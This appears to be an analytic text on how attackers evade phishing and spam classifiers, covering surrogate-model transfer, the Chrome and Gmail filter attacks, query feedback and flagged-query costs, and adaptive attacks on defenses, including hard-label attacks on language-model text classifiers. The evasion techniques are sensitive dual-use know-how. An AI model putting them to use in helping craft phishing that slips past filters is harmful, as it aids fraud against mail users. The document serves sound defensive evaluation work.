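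Retraining the classifier changes its weights, but a model that has learned the same task from nearly the same mail is likely to make many of the same mistakes, so an evasion of the old model may still work on the new one. An attacker can also learn about the weights through queries, by using the classifier's answers to train an imitation.

A provider cannot fully replace its training data after a leak. If last year's mail leaks, the provider can add new messages and drop old ones, but much of what the attacker learned will stay true. The attacker also doesn't need the exact data if a similar collection produces a similar model.

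Fresh randomness can meet both conditions. Suppose the classifier scores a new random selection of a message's sentences each time it runs. The provider can publish the selection rule, because there is no stored value that could leak or be discovered through queries. Carlini and colleagues contrast this kind of defense with one that adds the same random vector to every output. An attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the model's expected output from its actual output.

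A legitimate secret may still be ineffective. If a revised message passes on 30% of the random draws, an attacker who sends five copies has an 83% chance that at least one arrives, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. The provider's claim would therefore have to cover repeated attempts.

A provider can still keep its threshold and weights private, which takes little effort and may slow attackers down. But anyone making a claim that holds only while they stay private should state that condition.

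### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who cannot read the target's weights can search on a surrogate model instead. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) counts as a surrogate any model whose parameters the attacker can access. An evasion transfers if the attacker found it on the surrogate and it also works on the target. Against a phishing classifier, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects labeled messages like those the target learned from, or obtains a model that someone else has trained.
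2. The attacker trains the surrogate, which gives each message a score ŝ(x), and checks that it separates phishing from legitimate mail.
3. For a phishing message x, the attacker searches the permitted revisions Φ(x) for the one with the lowest ŝ. This is a white-box search, and the attacker can make as many attempts as the available computing time allows.
4. The attacker sends the result, x̂, to the target. It gets past the classifier if s(x̂) < τ.

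Only the last step touches the provider's system, so rate limits and monitoring cannot interfere with the search.

A revision that evades the surrogate is more likely to evade the target if the two models rely on much of the same evidence. If both give weight to a stock phrase, for example, removing it lowers both scores. But if the revision exploits an oddity of the surrogate, the target's score may not change. Attackers often look for one revision that evades several surrogates because it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any of them.

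The transfer rate is easy to confuse with the attack success rate. Suppose the provider has blocked 1,000 messages, the attacker finds evasions of the surrogate for 900 of them, and 270 of those also pass the target. The transfer rate is 270 out of 900, or 30%, but the attack success rate is 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. The gap widens when the surrogate is harder to evade.

### How much data the attacker has, and how similar it is

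The attacker's data limits how good the surrogate can be. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them partly by the data each attacker started with. It classifies the data's quality by how far it overlaps in distribution with the target's training data (not at all, partly or completely), and its quantity by whether there is enough to train a useful model. Suya and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could define "enough" by how close the surrogate comes to the target's accuracy.

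| Overlap with the target's data | Too little data to train a useful model | Enough data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many attacks, most of which use no data at all | No attacks |
| Partial | A few attacks | No attacks |
| Complete | Many attacks | Many attacks |

The two empty cells cover attackers with plenty of data that overlaps partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can usually collect plenty of roughly similar data but can rarely sample from the target's private source. A phisher with 200,000 public emails, many of them nearly twenty years old, is in that position. The survey also found no attack that combined partly overlapping data, in any quantity, with decision-only feedback. The survey ended in 2023 and covered only images, so the empty cells show a gap in that literature and don't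 imply that such attacks would fail.

Pretrained models let an attacker benefit from data without having any. Suya and colleagues count someone who only downloads a trained model as having no initial data, and judge quality by the data used to train the model. They warn that suitable models may be scarce outside image recognition, especially in security. For phishing, the usefulness of a pretrained model depends largely on how the provider built its classifier. Ahmed and Pourmoafi further trained a public version of DistilBERT on email. If a provider did the same with an open model, an attacker could download the same starting point and would have to estimate only the effect of the later training.

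### Where the surrogate differs from the target

Many transfer experiments give the attacker and the defender the same dataset and the same kind of model, which makes the attacker's surrogate model unrealistically good. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework that varies the source of the dataset, the model architecture and the balance between the classes. Each of these either matches the target or does not, which gives eight cases, from a complete match to a complete mismatch. Real attackers usually do not know which case they are in.

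The researchers trained 72 image classifiers on three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They took images from two search engines, used three architectures and varied the smaller class's share of the training data from 20% to 50%. They generated evasions on each classifier and tried them on every classifier for the same task, for a total of about 12,000 tests across seven attack methods.

Attack success dropped most visibly when the surrogate and the target had different architectures. Attacks that worked well between models of the same architecture often failed almost completely between models of different ones. Simple alterations that needed no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it, beat the optimized attacks in 24–30% of comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. Building a poorly matched surrogate may therefore gain the attacker little over generic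 changes.

When the target was trained on data with a 20/80 class split, it was easy to disguise a member of the smaller class as one of the larger and very hard to do the reverse. Phishing is the smaller class in real mail, so this would favor the phisher if the provider trains on mail in its natural proportions. However, the phisher's own data is likely to have a different balance. For example, Ahmed and Pourmoafi's combined public corpus was 52% phishing.

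These results come from photographs, so readers should not assume the percentages hold for email, though the framework still applies. A provider that reports a transfer test should say whether the surrogate shared the deployed classifier's data source, architecture and class balance, because a surrogate that shares all three represents an attacker with inside knowledge.

### A classifier inside the browser

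*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined the phishing page filter that Google shipped in Chrome, which then had over a billion users. Google trained the filter on its own servers, but it ran on the user's computer, so anyone who installed Chrome had a copy.

For each page, the browser first checked its blocklists. If the page was on none of them, the filter computed a score between 0 and 1. If the score was 0.5 or above, the browser sent the page's address to Google's servers for a further check and blocked the page if they confirmed that it was phishing. If the score was below 0.5, the browser treated the page as legitimate without checking with the servers.

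Liang and colleagues found that the filter was a logistic regression model with 2,130 scoring rules built from 1,009 features. They could read the weights from the browser's memory, and the threshold was fixed. To protect the features, Google stored only their hashes, which are scrambled values that are easy to compute from a word but infeasible to reverse directly. But the features were mostly ordinary phrases and parts of web addresses, so the researchers could hash large collections of candidates and look for matches. This let them fully recover 1,807 rules (84.8%) and parts of another 196.

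They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features that counted as signs of a legitimate page or by removing features that counted as signs of phishing. Each method got all 100 past the filter. The score of one imitation of a bank's login page fell from 0.9986 to 0.2784.

This attacker knew the model type, the weights, the threshold and most of the features, but not the training data, which did not matter. The attacker also had no access to Google's server-side classifier, but did not need to know anything about it, because a page that scored below 0.5 never reached it. Keeping one component secret gives little protection if a public component decides whether the secret one runs.

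The hashed features fail both of Carlini's conditions because Google could not change them without redesigning the rules, and anyone with a copy of the browser and a long enough word list could recover them. Liang and colleagues considered longer phrases, closed source code and obfuscated code as remedies. They concluded that each would slow an attacker but not stop one, and that protecting a classifier on the user's device remained an open problem.

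Lei and colleagues later attacked a newer version of the same filter, assuming three levels of attacker knowledge. The white-box attacker knew nearly all the rules and weights. The grey-box attacker knew the rules but not the weights, which is realistic because Google retrained the filter daily. The black-box attacker knew neither but could query the filter without limit and see the score, which the researchers obtained by modifying the browser's code. A phisher attacking a server-side filter would not normally have that access.

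All three attackers eventually got all 305 detected phishing pages past the filter. Knowing more about the filter mainly reduced the work required. For pages that started with scores between 0.9 and 1, the white-box attacker changed 1.7 features on average, the grey-box attacker 6.9 and the black-box attacker 7.5. The black-box average excludes seven difficult pages that each needed at least 543 additions.

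The ranking reversed when Lei and colleagues used the filter as a surrogate and tested the altered pages on TrafficLight, a closed phishing detector from the security company Bitdefender. TrafficLight had caught 32 of the 305 original pages. It missed 26 of the black-box attacker's altered versions of those 32 pages, 16 of the grey-box attacker's and none of the white-box attacker's. Lei and colleagues suggest that the white-box attacker's few changes were too specific to Google's rules, while the black-box attacker had changed more of the page. The sample is small, but their explanation is plausible, because a page altered only until it scores just below one model's threshold may still be caught by a different model.

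### A closed pipeline with a public component

Gmail's malware scanning runs entirely on Google's servers, but one component was public. When Nasr and colleagues, who included Google researchers, studied the system, it first ran a quick scan for known malware. File-type classifiers then routed the file to a specialized scanner, which looked for malware specific to that file type. One of these classifiers was Magika, a neural network that Google had released as open source. An attacker who could make Magika misclassify a PDF could have the file sent to the wrong scanner and would not have to fool the right one.

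The researchers suspected that Gmail used the publicly released weights of Magika, a file-type classifier, and their tests with files sent through Gmail were consistent with this. That made a white-box attack possible. On 1,130 files covering 113 file types, changing five bytes caused a wrong classification in 90% of cases, but those changes could break the file. When the researchers allowed only changes that kept the format valid, on seven common file types, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90%.

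The 90% success rate is for attacks on Magika, not Gmail. The only evidence for the whole pipeline is one demonstration, done with Google's permission, in which the researchers sent a malicious PDF from one of their accounts to another. They had to choose a sample that common antivirus scanners missed, alter it to get past older file-type checks, and remove its file extension, which could keep some recipients from opening it. The files in the demonstration are the only ones in which they confirmed that the malware still worked. The demonstration shows that the route existed, but not how often it would have worked.

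The study then measured how much Google would gain by keeping its production weights private. Its "black-box" attacker still knows the architecture, the training code and where to find similar data, but not the weights or a small set of secrets. When the defender only retrained the model, evasions found on one surrogate transferred 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. The attacker could raise that rate by training more surrogates and fooling all of them at once. Concealing which parts of each file the model reads also helped at first, but attackers with up to 4,096 surrogates again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

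A secret key worked better. Before the model reads a file, the system scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. The model is trained on data scrambled with the same key. Without the key, an attacker who knows the whole procedure can still be unable to build a close surrogate. Against this defense, an attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling took less than a microsecond per file, and Google deployed the defense in Gmail.

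This follows Kerckhoffs' advice to publish the method and protect a key, though it does not fully meet Carlini's two conditions. A new key requires training a new model, so replacing the key is possible but not quick. The defense stops an attacker from using the public model as a shortcut, but Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can search directly against the production system with a large enough budget could still get through.

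The scrambling might not work for a phishing filter. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it did little harm to accuracy because file types differ so much from one another, and they found that more rounds of AES reduced accuracy considerably. A real invoice reminder and a fraudulent one differ much more subtly, and scrambling them could destroy the evidence the classifier needs.

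## What the attacker can query and what each query costs

An attacker without access to the weights or the key can still send messages to the production system and watch what happens to them. A mail filter must act on every message, and a sender who can see the result learns from it. How useful this is to the attacker depends on how much they can see and how many messages they can send.

### What a query to an email filter is

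Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that a spammer can open a dummy account with a webmail service, send messages to it as queries, and observe how the filter treats each one. Public mail providers let almost anybody open an account, but they don't let strangers submit text directly to the model and get an answer back, as a laboratory attacker can.

The attacker can find a test message in the inbox, in the spam folder, or nowhere. A missing message is hard to interpret, since the provider may have refused it because of the server it came from, quarantined it where only administrators can see it, or held it while a sandbox checks its links. The other two results are clearer, but they also depend on the sender's reputation and can change if the provider later removes a delivered message. If the provider adapts its filter to each user, a new test account may also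 be treated differently from one that someone has used for years.

Suppose the phisher in the running example rewords a blocked message, resends it and finds it in the spam folder too. The new wording may still score above τ, or the first message may have damaged the server's reputation so that no wording would have got through. The phisher can test the server's reputation by sending a harmless message from it, but that takes another query and rules out only one explanation.

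An attacker can also get feedback without a mailbox. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) lists non-delivery reports, errors that the receiving server returns during delivery, and web bugs, which are tiny remote images that reveal when someone opens a message. It adds that cutting off all feedback defeats an attack that relies on it. A company that runs its own filter and gives mailboxes only to its staff can cut off nearly all feedback, but a public webmail provider cannot, because it would have to hide from its own users whether their mail had arrived. If a company buys filtering from a large provider, an attacker can probably get a mailbox with the same provider, but some of the results will be misleading because the company has its own rules and settings.

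### Inbox checks for sale

Criminals can buy this kind of test ready-made. *SpamGPT* (2025), an article by the security vendor Varonis, describes a $5,000 toolkit sold on underground forums. Its inbox-checking module sends test emails to mailboxes that the operator controls, then logs in to see whether they arrived. If an email went to the spam folder, the operator can change the wording or switch to another mail server before starting the campaign. One screenshot shows 20 sending servers and 4 test mailboxes.

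Varonis sells security products, and its account rests on the toolkit's interface and the sellers' advertising, which promises guaranteed delivery to the inbox. The article gives neither the number of buyers nor a measured success rate. It is good evidence that criminals can get feedback from mail filters without technical skill, but only weak evidence of how well they use that feedback. The toolkit offers a choice between new wording and a new server, which suggests that its makers think of a query as a test of the whole deployed system.

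### Four levels of feedback

Suya and colleagues separate attackers who can query the target before the final attack from those who cannot, and divide the first group by what the target returns. The resulting four levels apply to phishing as follows.

| Level | What the attacker sees before the final attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Nothing | A company filter, where the attacker has no mailbox and gets no error messages |
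| Hard label | The decision | A test mailbox that shows inbox or spam folder |
| Top-k scores | Scores for the k highest-ranked classes | A service that sorts pages into many categories and reports the top few |
| Full scores | Scores for every class | A filter that writes its phishing score into each message |

For a classifier with only two classes, the last two levels are usually the same. If the scores are probabilities and the classifier outputs "phishing, 0.93", the score for "legitimate" must be 0.07.

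Even hard-label feedback helps an attacker much more than no feedback. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 490,000 labeled Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who adds words typical of legitimate mail. A spammer without feedback had to choose the words by comparing public collections of ordinary text with spam. Using the best of these lists, the spammer had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could send test messages needed 30. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam.

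These filters ran at a false positive rate of 10%, far above the 0.1% of the running example. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, as one would expect from a higher threshold. This suggests that an attacker would need to add even fewer words to get past a filter at 0.1%.

### When a score did not help

Suya and colleagues found a case where an attack that used less feedback worked better than one that used more. The attacker had up to 100,000 queries to make an image classifier give one particular wrong label, and each answer contained the top label and its score. They adapted a strong attack designed for full scores to this setting, but at most query counts it did worse than SignFlip, an existing attack that uses only the label.

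A score-based search is guided by the score of the target label. With only the top-1 score, the attacker could see that score only while the target label was already on top, so the search lost most of its guidance. SignFlip kept the target label on top throughout and ignored the score. It also built on years of work on hard-label attacks, while the survey found only one earlier attack designed for top-k scores.

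This result reflects the available attacks and doesn't show that scores are harmless. At 10,000 queries, the best full-score attacks almost always succeeded, while the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the time. An attacker who receives scores can always ignore them and run a hard-label attack, so the best possible attack with scores is at least as strong as the best one without. A provider whose system leaks scores should therefore test it with both score-based and hard-label attacks and report whichever does better.

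### How much information one answer carries

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. It carries less if the attacker can predict it. If a share p of the answers is "blocked", the average information per answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When half the test messages get through, each answer gives the attacker at most H(0.5) = 1 bit on average. The running example's classifier blocks 95% of unmodified phishing, and if it blocks the same share of the test messages, that limit falls to H(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits. Picking out one of a million equally likely possibilities takes about 20 bits, so the attacker needs at least 20 answers if half the messages get through and about 70 if only 5% do.

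The two answers behind this average carry very different amounts of information. At a 95% block rate, "blocked" carries only 0.07 bits because the attacker expected it, while "delivered" carries 4.3 bits. Lowd and Meek also note that a spammer whose messages are always blocked learns very little. Their attack avoids this by first finding two similar messages, one that the filter barely blocks and one that it barely lets through. Small changes to messages this close to the filter's decision boundary often alter the decision, so each answer is harder to predict.

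Noise further reduces the information each answer gives. Suppose that reputation, delay and personalization together reverse one answer in ten at random. An answer near the boundary then gives 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits instead of 1, and at a 95% block rate the information falls from 0.29 bits to about 0.12. In practice the errors would be systematic. A server with a bad reputation gets the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the query from that server would not help.

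These figures limit how fast an attacker can learn about the filter. An attacker who needs only one message to get through can stop at the first "delivered" result, perhaps without learning much. The limit matters more to an attacker who wants to copy the filter or find the smallest change that gets a message through.

A score carries much more information than a decision. If the attacker can distinguish 1,000 values of the score, one answer can carry up to 10 bits. More importantly, a score can change even when the decision does not. An edit that lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.91 is progress, but an attacker who sees only "blocked" both times cannot tell.

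For the simplest filters, scores reveal everything. A linear filter computes

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D + b,

where each x is a feature such as the presence of a word, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The attacker has D + 1 unknowns, and every score supplies one equation. As Nelson and colleagues observe, D + 1 well-chosen queries are therefore enough to recover the whole filter. An attacker interested in 1,000 words needs 1,001 of them, provided that the scores are exact and nothing else about the message changes.

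### The Proofpoint case

A system that seems to give only decisions may also expose its scores. On 30 March 2020, MITRE, which maintains the public list of known software vulnerabilities, published such a case in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, as CVE-2019-20634. According to the entry, an attacker could collect the filter's scores from email headers, train a copy of the model on them, and use the copy to write emails that would score well. The case's entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, refers to a talk at the 2019 DerbyCon security conference.

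Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how the filter's scores leaked. The filter wrote scoring details into each message's header, mainly so that customers could see them in downstream software. If a message was addressed to a nonexistent recipient and the customer had not set the filter to check recipients, the filter passed it on to the customer's own mail server. That server could not deliver the message and returned it to the sender with the scores still in the header, so the attacker did not need a mailbox at the company to read them.

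The company rated the problem 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low severity, and gave several reasons why the copied model would be of limited use:

- The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.
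- The scores served only to detect spam, and other parts of the product looked for viruses and malware.

The third reason is the strongest. If scoring differs between recipients, a model trained on scores for one address may be wrong about another. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a copy of the old rules may still rank most wordings correctly, just as an evasion can still work after the classifier is retrained. The first reason is also limited, because an intermediate score can still predict the final decision well, and Proofpoint does not state how closely the two agree.

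Neither side published evidence of how many emails the copied model helped to deliver. The severity rating does not show this either, because it counts only a small loss of confidentiality from the leaked scores and excludes any phishing that the scores might help someone deliver.

Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on the recipient check, and said they could also remove the scoring header without making the filter less effective. Each customer controls both settings, so the same filter could give an attacker only hard labels at one company and scores at another. A provider whose threat model assumes hard-label feedback has to check what its software writes into messages and error reports, and what its customers' servers send back.

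### From hundreds of thousands of queries to 100

Published query counts have fallen steeply in twenty years, although the attackers' tasks differ between studies. In *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the attacker sends messages to a test account to see which ones the filter blocks, and tries to get a spam message through with as few changed words as possible. Lowd and Meek proved that their method never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes, then simulated it on filters trained on Hotmail messages.

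The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the type of filter and the list of words the attacker could use. The longest took almost 6.5 million. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians ranged from 9,000 to 25,000. An attacker who received exact scores from the same linear filters could have recovered the weights of all 1,000 words with 1,001 queries. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack failed at the first step because it never found two messages that the filter classified differently.

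No spammer would send 261,000 test messages to improve one email. Lowd and Meek designed the method so they could prove things about it, and they note that an attacker with some knowledge of the field could succeed with far fewer messages. Much of the effort also went into keeping the number of changes close to the minimum, which a phisher who is free to rewrite the message has no reason to do.

In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) altered phishing web pages so that they completely evaded detectors within 30 queries. Their attack searches among 14 new kinds of edit that leave a page looking and working as before. They tested it on the detectors from the *SpacePhish* study, where simple changes to a page had only a modest effect on most models.

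Two assumptions made the 30-query result possible. First, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each query, so the search could keep any edit that lowered it. Second, the edits closely matched the detectors under attack. The threat model assumed that the attacker did not know which features the detectors used, but Montaruli and colleagues designed edits against all the features most common in published work, and the detectors used those features. Prior knowledge can replace queries, so a count of 30 means little without a statement of what the attacker knew at the start. The researchers did not test whether 30 queries would be enough for an attacker who saw only "phishing" or "legitimate".

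Two papers from 2026 try to keep query counts low when the model returns only a label, known as a hard label. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses part of its query budget to find the few words that keep the model's decision from changing, then replaces them with synonyms. Compared with seven other attacks on text classifiers under a limit of 100 queries, it generally combined a high success rate with few changes, on both small models and larger language models. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from an altered text that already fools the model. It tries synonyms in randomly chosen positions and uses the results so far to estimate which positions matter most. Guo, Zhong and colleagues report better results than earlier hard-label attacks on six language models, including GPT-4o. They study small budgets because queries cost money and many similar inputs can expose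 the attacker.

Neither paper tested phishing email. The *PivotAttack* experiments used product and film reviews, questions on general topics and pairs of sentences. Swapping synonyms in a review gives the attacker far fewer options than rewriting a phishing message, but the attacker does not have to keep a link working or persuade anyone to act. The papers do show that a budget of 100 hard-label queries is now large enough to be worth testing. The running example's claim allows 100 test messages, and a provider that makes such a claim should test it with attacks designed for that budget.

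### When blocked queries cost more

A limit of 100 queries treats all queries alike. To a phisher they are not alike, because a delivered test message has almost no consequences and a blocked one can hurt the reputation of the server that sent it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, put this into a formula:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

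The attacker sends Q_total queries, of which the classifier labels Q_flagged as malicious. Each query costs c₀, and each flagged query costs an additional c_flagged. Flagging depends only on the classifier's decision, so a harmless message wrongly labeled malicious counts as flagged, and a successful evasion does not.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing hard-label attacks on an image classifier and found that the system would have flagged between 50% and 84% of each attack's queries. RayS made the fewest queries overall, 328, of which 244 would have been flagged.

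The researchers then changed how the attacks search. Many attacks repeatedly look for the point between a passing image and a flagged one where the classifier's decision changes. With 1,000 steps between the two images, a binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, finds that point in about 10 queries, about half of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the passing image may take up to 1,000 queries, but the search stops at the first one flagged. Taking large steps first and then small ones requires at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. The paper's title refers to the egg-dropping puzzle, which has the same structure. The goal is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

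All three searches find the same 10 bits of information. The binary search obtains about two bits for each flagged query, while the slow search obtains all ten for a single flagged query.

The modified attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. Some needed moderately more queries in total. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the modified RayS needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original needed 225, of which 172 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta's published policy describes, the modified attack uses up 12 accounts and the original 25. Other modified attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many total queries as the originals.

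The commercial detector was also harder to evade than the laboratory models. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is because it accepts only real image files, whose colors come in fixed steps, while the original attacks rely on much finer differences. Email text changes in even larger steps, since a phisher cannot change half a word. There is also no obvious straight line from a harmless message to a fraudulent one. For both reasons, the savings measured on images may not carry over to email.

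### What the cost ratio should be

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the posting limits and penalties on Facebook and X that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) shows that ordinary queries still matter, so the ratio shouldn't be treated as infinite. One of the modified attacks makes about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends accounts after 5 to 10 violations, the 100 flagged queries would use up about 10 accounts. The million ordinary queries would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time the daily limit ran out.

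Their own method works for any ratio. They write the cost as

cost = N_flagged · c* + N_other · 1,

where c* is the whole cost of a flagged query, measured in ordinary queries. The search then divides the remaining range in the proportion 1 to c*, with the smaller part on the safe side. At c* = 1 this is binary search, and as c* grows it approaches the step-by-step search. At c* = 1,000, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much. Over whole attacks, Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% on earlier methods in some settings.

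A small example shows how the ratio decides which attack is better. Attack A makes 600 queries, of which 400 are flagged. Attack B makes 3,000, of which 100 are flagged. Their costs are

A: 600c₀ + 400c_flagged

B: 3,000c₀ + 100c_flagged

B costs less when the extra cost of a flagged query is more than 8 times the base cost (300c_flagged > 2,400c₀). The totals below use c₀ = 1.

| Extra cost of a flagged query | Cost of A | Cost of B |
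|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| 8 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 40,600 | 13,000 |

Salmani and colleagues include the base cost in c*, so the turning point in their notation is c* = 9. Mixing up the two definitions gives a ratio that is off by one, which hardly matters at 1,000 but does at 2.

Ranking attacks by total queries can be misleading, because a query that gets flagged may cost a phisher more than one that passes. *PivotAttack* counts every query equally toward its budget. It works outward from the original text through versions that the model still classifies the same way, so against a phishing filter, most of its queries would probably be flagged. An attack that starts from a version that already passes might use more queries and still cost a phisher less.

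### Costs and budgets in email

Nobody has published a cost ratio for phishing email to replace the figures for Facebook and X. The base cost of sending a message is tiny. The extra cost of a flagged message falls mainly on the sending server, the sending domain and the link. A test message with the campaign's real link may put that link on a blocklist before the campaign begins, but if the attacker changes the link, they are no longer testing the same message.

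The formula also assumes that every flagged query harms the attacker equally, which is doubtful for email. The first few may have no visible effect, and the next may get the sending server blocked. The filter then rejects everything from that server regardless of content, so further queries from it reveal nothing about the text. Attack A, with its 400 flagged queries, might never finish.

Attackers can reduce these penalties by spreading out their queries. Nelson and colleagues mention spammers who open several webmail accounts or slow down their sending. An attacker's query budget is therefore the limit per sender multiplied by the number of senders the attacker can obtain, unless the provider can link the messages to each other. For example, if a provider stops trusting a server after five flagged messages, the operator in the Varonis screenshot, who has 20 servers, could make 100 flagged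 queries before losing all the servers.

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report both Q_total and Q_flagged so that readers can apply their own costs. They also suggest that defenders measure how many flagged queries an attacker has to make before an attack works. In the running example, the provider could restate its limit as 100 test messages across all of the attacker's accounts and servers, with at most 20 flagged. A phisher who starts from a blocked message and tries random rewordings, 95% of which are blocked, would then reach the limit on flagged messages after about 21 messages on average.

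## What it means for an attacker to be adaptive

A phisher who sends random rewordings until one gets through learns nothing from one message that helps with the next. Few people would call that attacker adaptive, but researchers disagree on what makes an attacker adaptive. They use the word for three different abilities, and an attacker can have any one of them without the other two.

Suppose the mail provider in the running example adds a similarity check, which blocks any message that closely resembles one it has recently blocked.

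- A defense-aware attacker designs the attack with knowledge of how the defense works. One who has read about the similarity check writes an entirely new message, sends it once and never learns what became of it.
- A feedback-driven attacker chooses each query in the light of earlier responses. One who has never heard of the check sends slight variations to a test mailbox, sees that none of them arrive, and tries bigger changes.
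- A long-term attacker changes methods over months as the provider retrains. A gang might use one template until its income falls and then buy another, without studying the filter or sending a single test message.

The gang reacts to its falling income, but not to what happens to any particular message. The filter also changes between templates, whereas a feedback-driven attacker can usually treat it as fixed during an attack.

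*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack "adapted" if its designer knew the defense and "self-adaptive" if it adjusts itself to the system's responses. The paper then shortens "self-adaptive" to "adaptive", while most work on testing defenses uses "adaptive" for attacks whose designer knew the defense. A claim of robustness to adaptive attacks can therefore refer to either kind of attack, and many such claims cover only one.

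### A black-box attacker who knows the design

An attacker with only black-box access can still know how the defense works. For example, a phisher can know that a similarity check exists, and roughly how it works, without having seen any of the classifier's parameters. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a tester should assume that the phisher knows this.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets a higher minimum for a convincing threat model. The attacker should have at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and query access, though the weights may stay secret. This attacker is black-box in the sense used here and can still be both defense-aware and feedback-driven. The minimum is a cautious assumption for testing and doesn't describe what phishers typically know.

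Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If one defense takes one second to break and another takes ten, the one that takes ten is no more robust. The objection applies to limits on a phisher's search on a surrogate model, but not to a limit of 100 test messages, because the provider can count those messages and react to them.

Knowing the design also makes feedback more useful. Suppose a phisher changes one sentence of a blocked message, and the provider blocks the new version too. A phisher who knows about the similarity check will realize that it would have blocked almost any version that close to the original, so they can't infer much about the new sentence. Without that knowledge, they would probably conclude that the new sentence was no better than the old one.

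### Attacks designed for one defense

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model. The order matters because designers who test a defense while they build it tend to adjust it until their own attack fails, so the result shows mainly that the defense stops that attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to test data in machine learning, which developers must not use for training. If the designers later change the defense, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

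Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine defenses for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven worked by obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to find the change to an input that moves the model's output fastest. This blocked the usual way of finding the classifiers' errors but did not remove them. By approximating the missing gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that each defense's designers had set.

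About a third of new defenses came with an adaptive test in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. They bypassed all thirteen using existing techniques and found that most added no robustness. In many cases, the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense and had not worked out what would break their own.

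One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested was meant to detect manipulated images by adding random noise and measuring how much the classifier's scores changed. Existing attacks produced images that lay unusually close to the decision boundary or received unusually high confidence, and the designers reported that the defense detected 71% of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made manipulated images that each received nearly the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero once their search also accounted for the noise. A phishing filter that recognizes machine-written messages by a stylistic pattern of today's tools may have the same weakness, because an attacker who knows about the pattern can look for a way to avoid it.

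Tramèr and colleagues also give a simple check for adaptive tests. An adaptive attack should almost always do much better than an oblivious one, which ignores the defense. If it does not, it was probably designed badly. The check exposed a problem with a defense that blends each image with several others before classifying it. Without blending, the model classified 42.5% of attacked images correctly. With blending, the designers reported 63.4% against an oblivious attack and about 57% against their adaptive attack, which averaged the results of several attacks that had failed individually. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of a single search, accuracy fell to 43.9%, which showed that nearly all the apparent protection had come from the weakness of the earlier test.

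A weak attack can pass the check. The designers' adaptive attack beat the oblivious one by about six percentage points but still missed most of the damage a better attack could do.

All thirteen tests were white-box, twelve on images and one on speech recognition, so their percentages do not carry over to a phisher with 100 test messages. The lesson about testing does seem to be general, since researchers who later tuned general attack methods to each of twelve language-model defenses bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

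### Whether the design work can be automated

If every defense needs its own attack, a provider that changes its filter every month needs skilled people to attack each new version. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that software could not replace such people. AutoAttack, then the best automated tool, covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely. They also argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it, so a fixed set of attacks will always miss some weak defenses.

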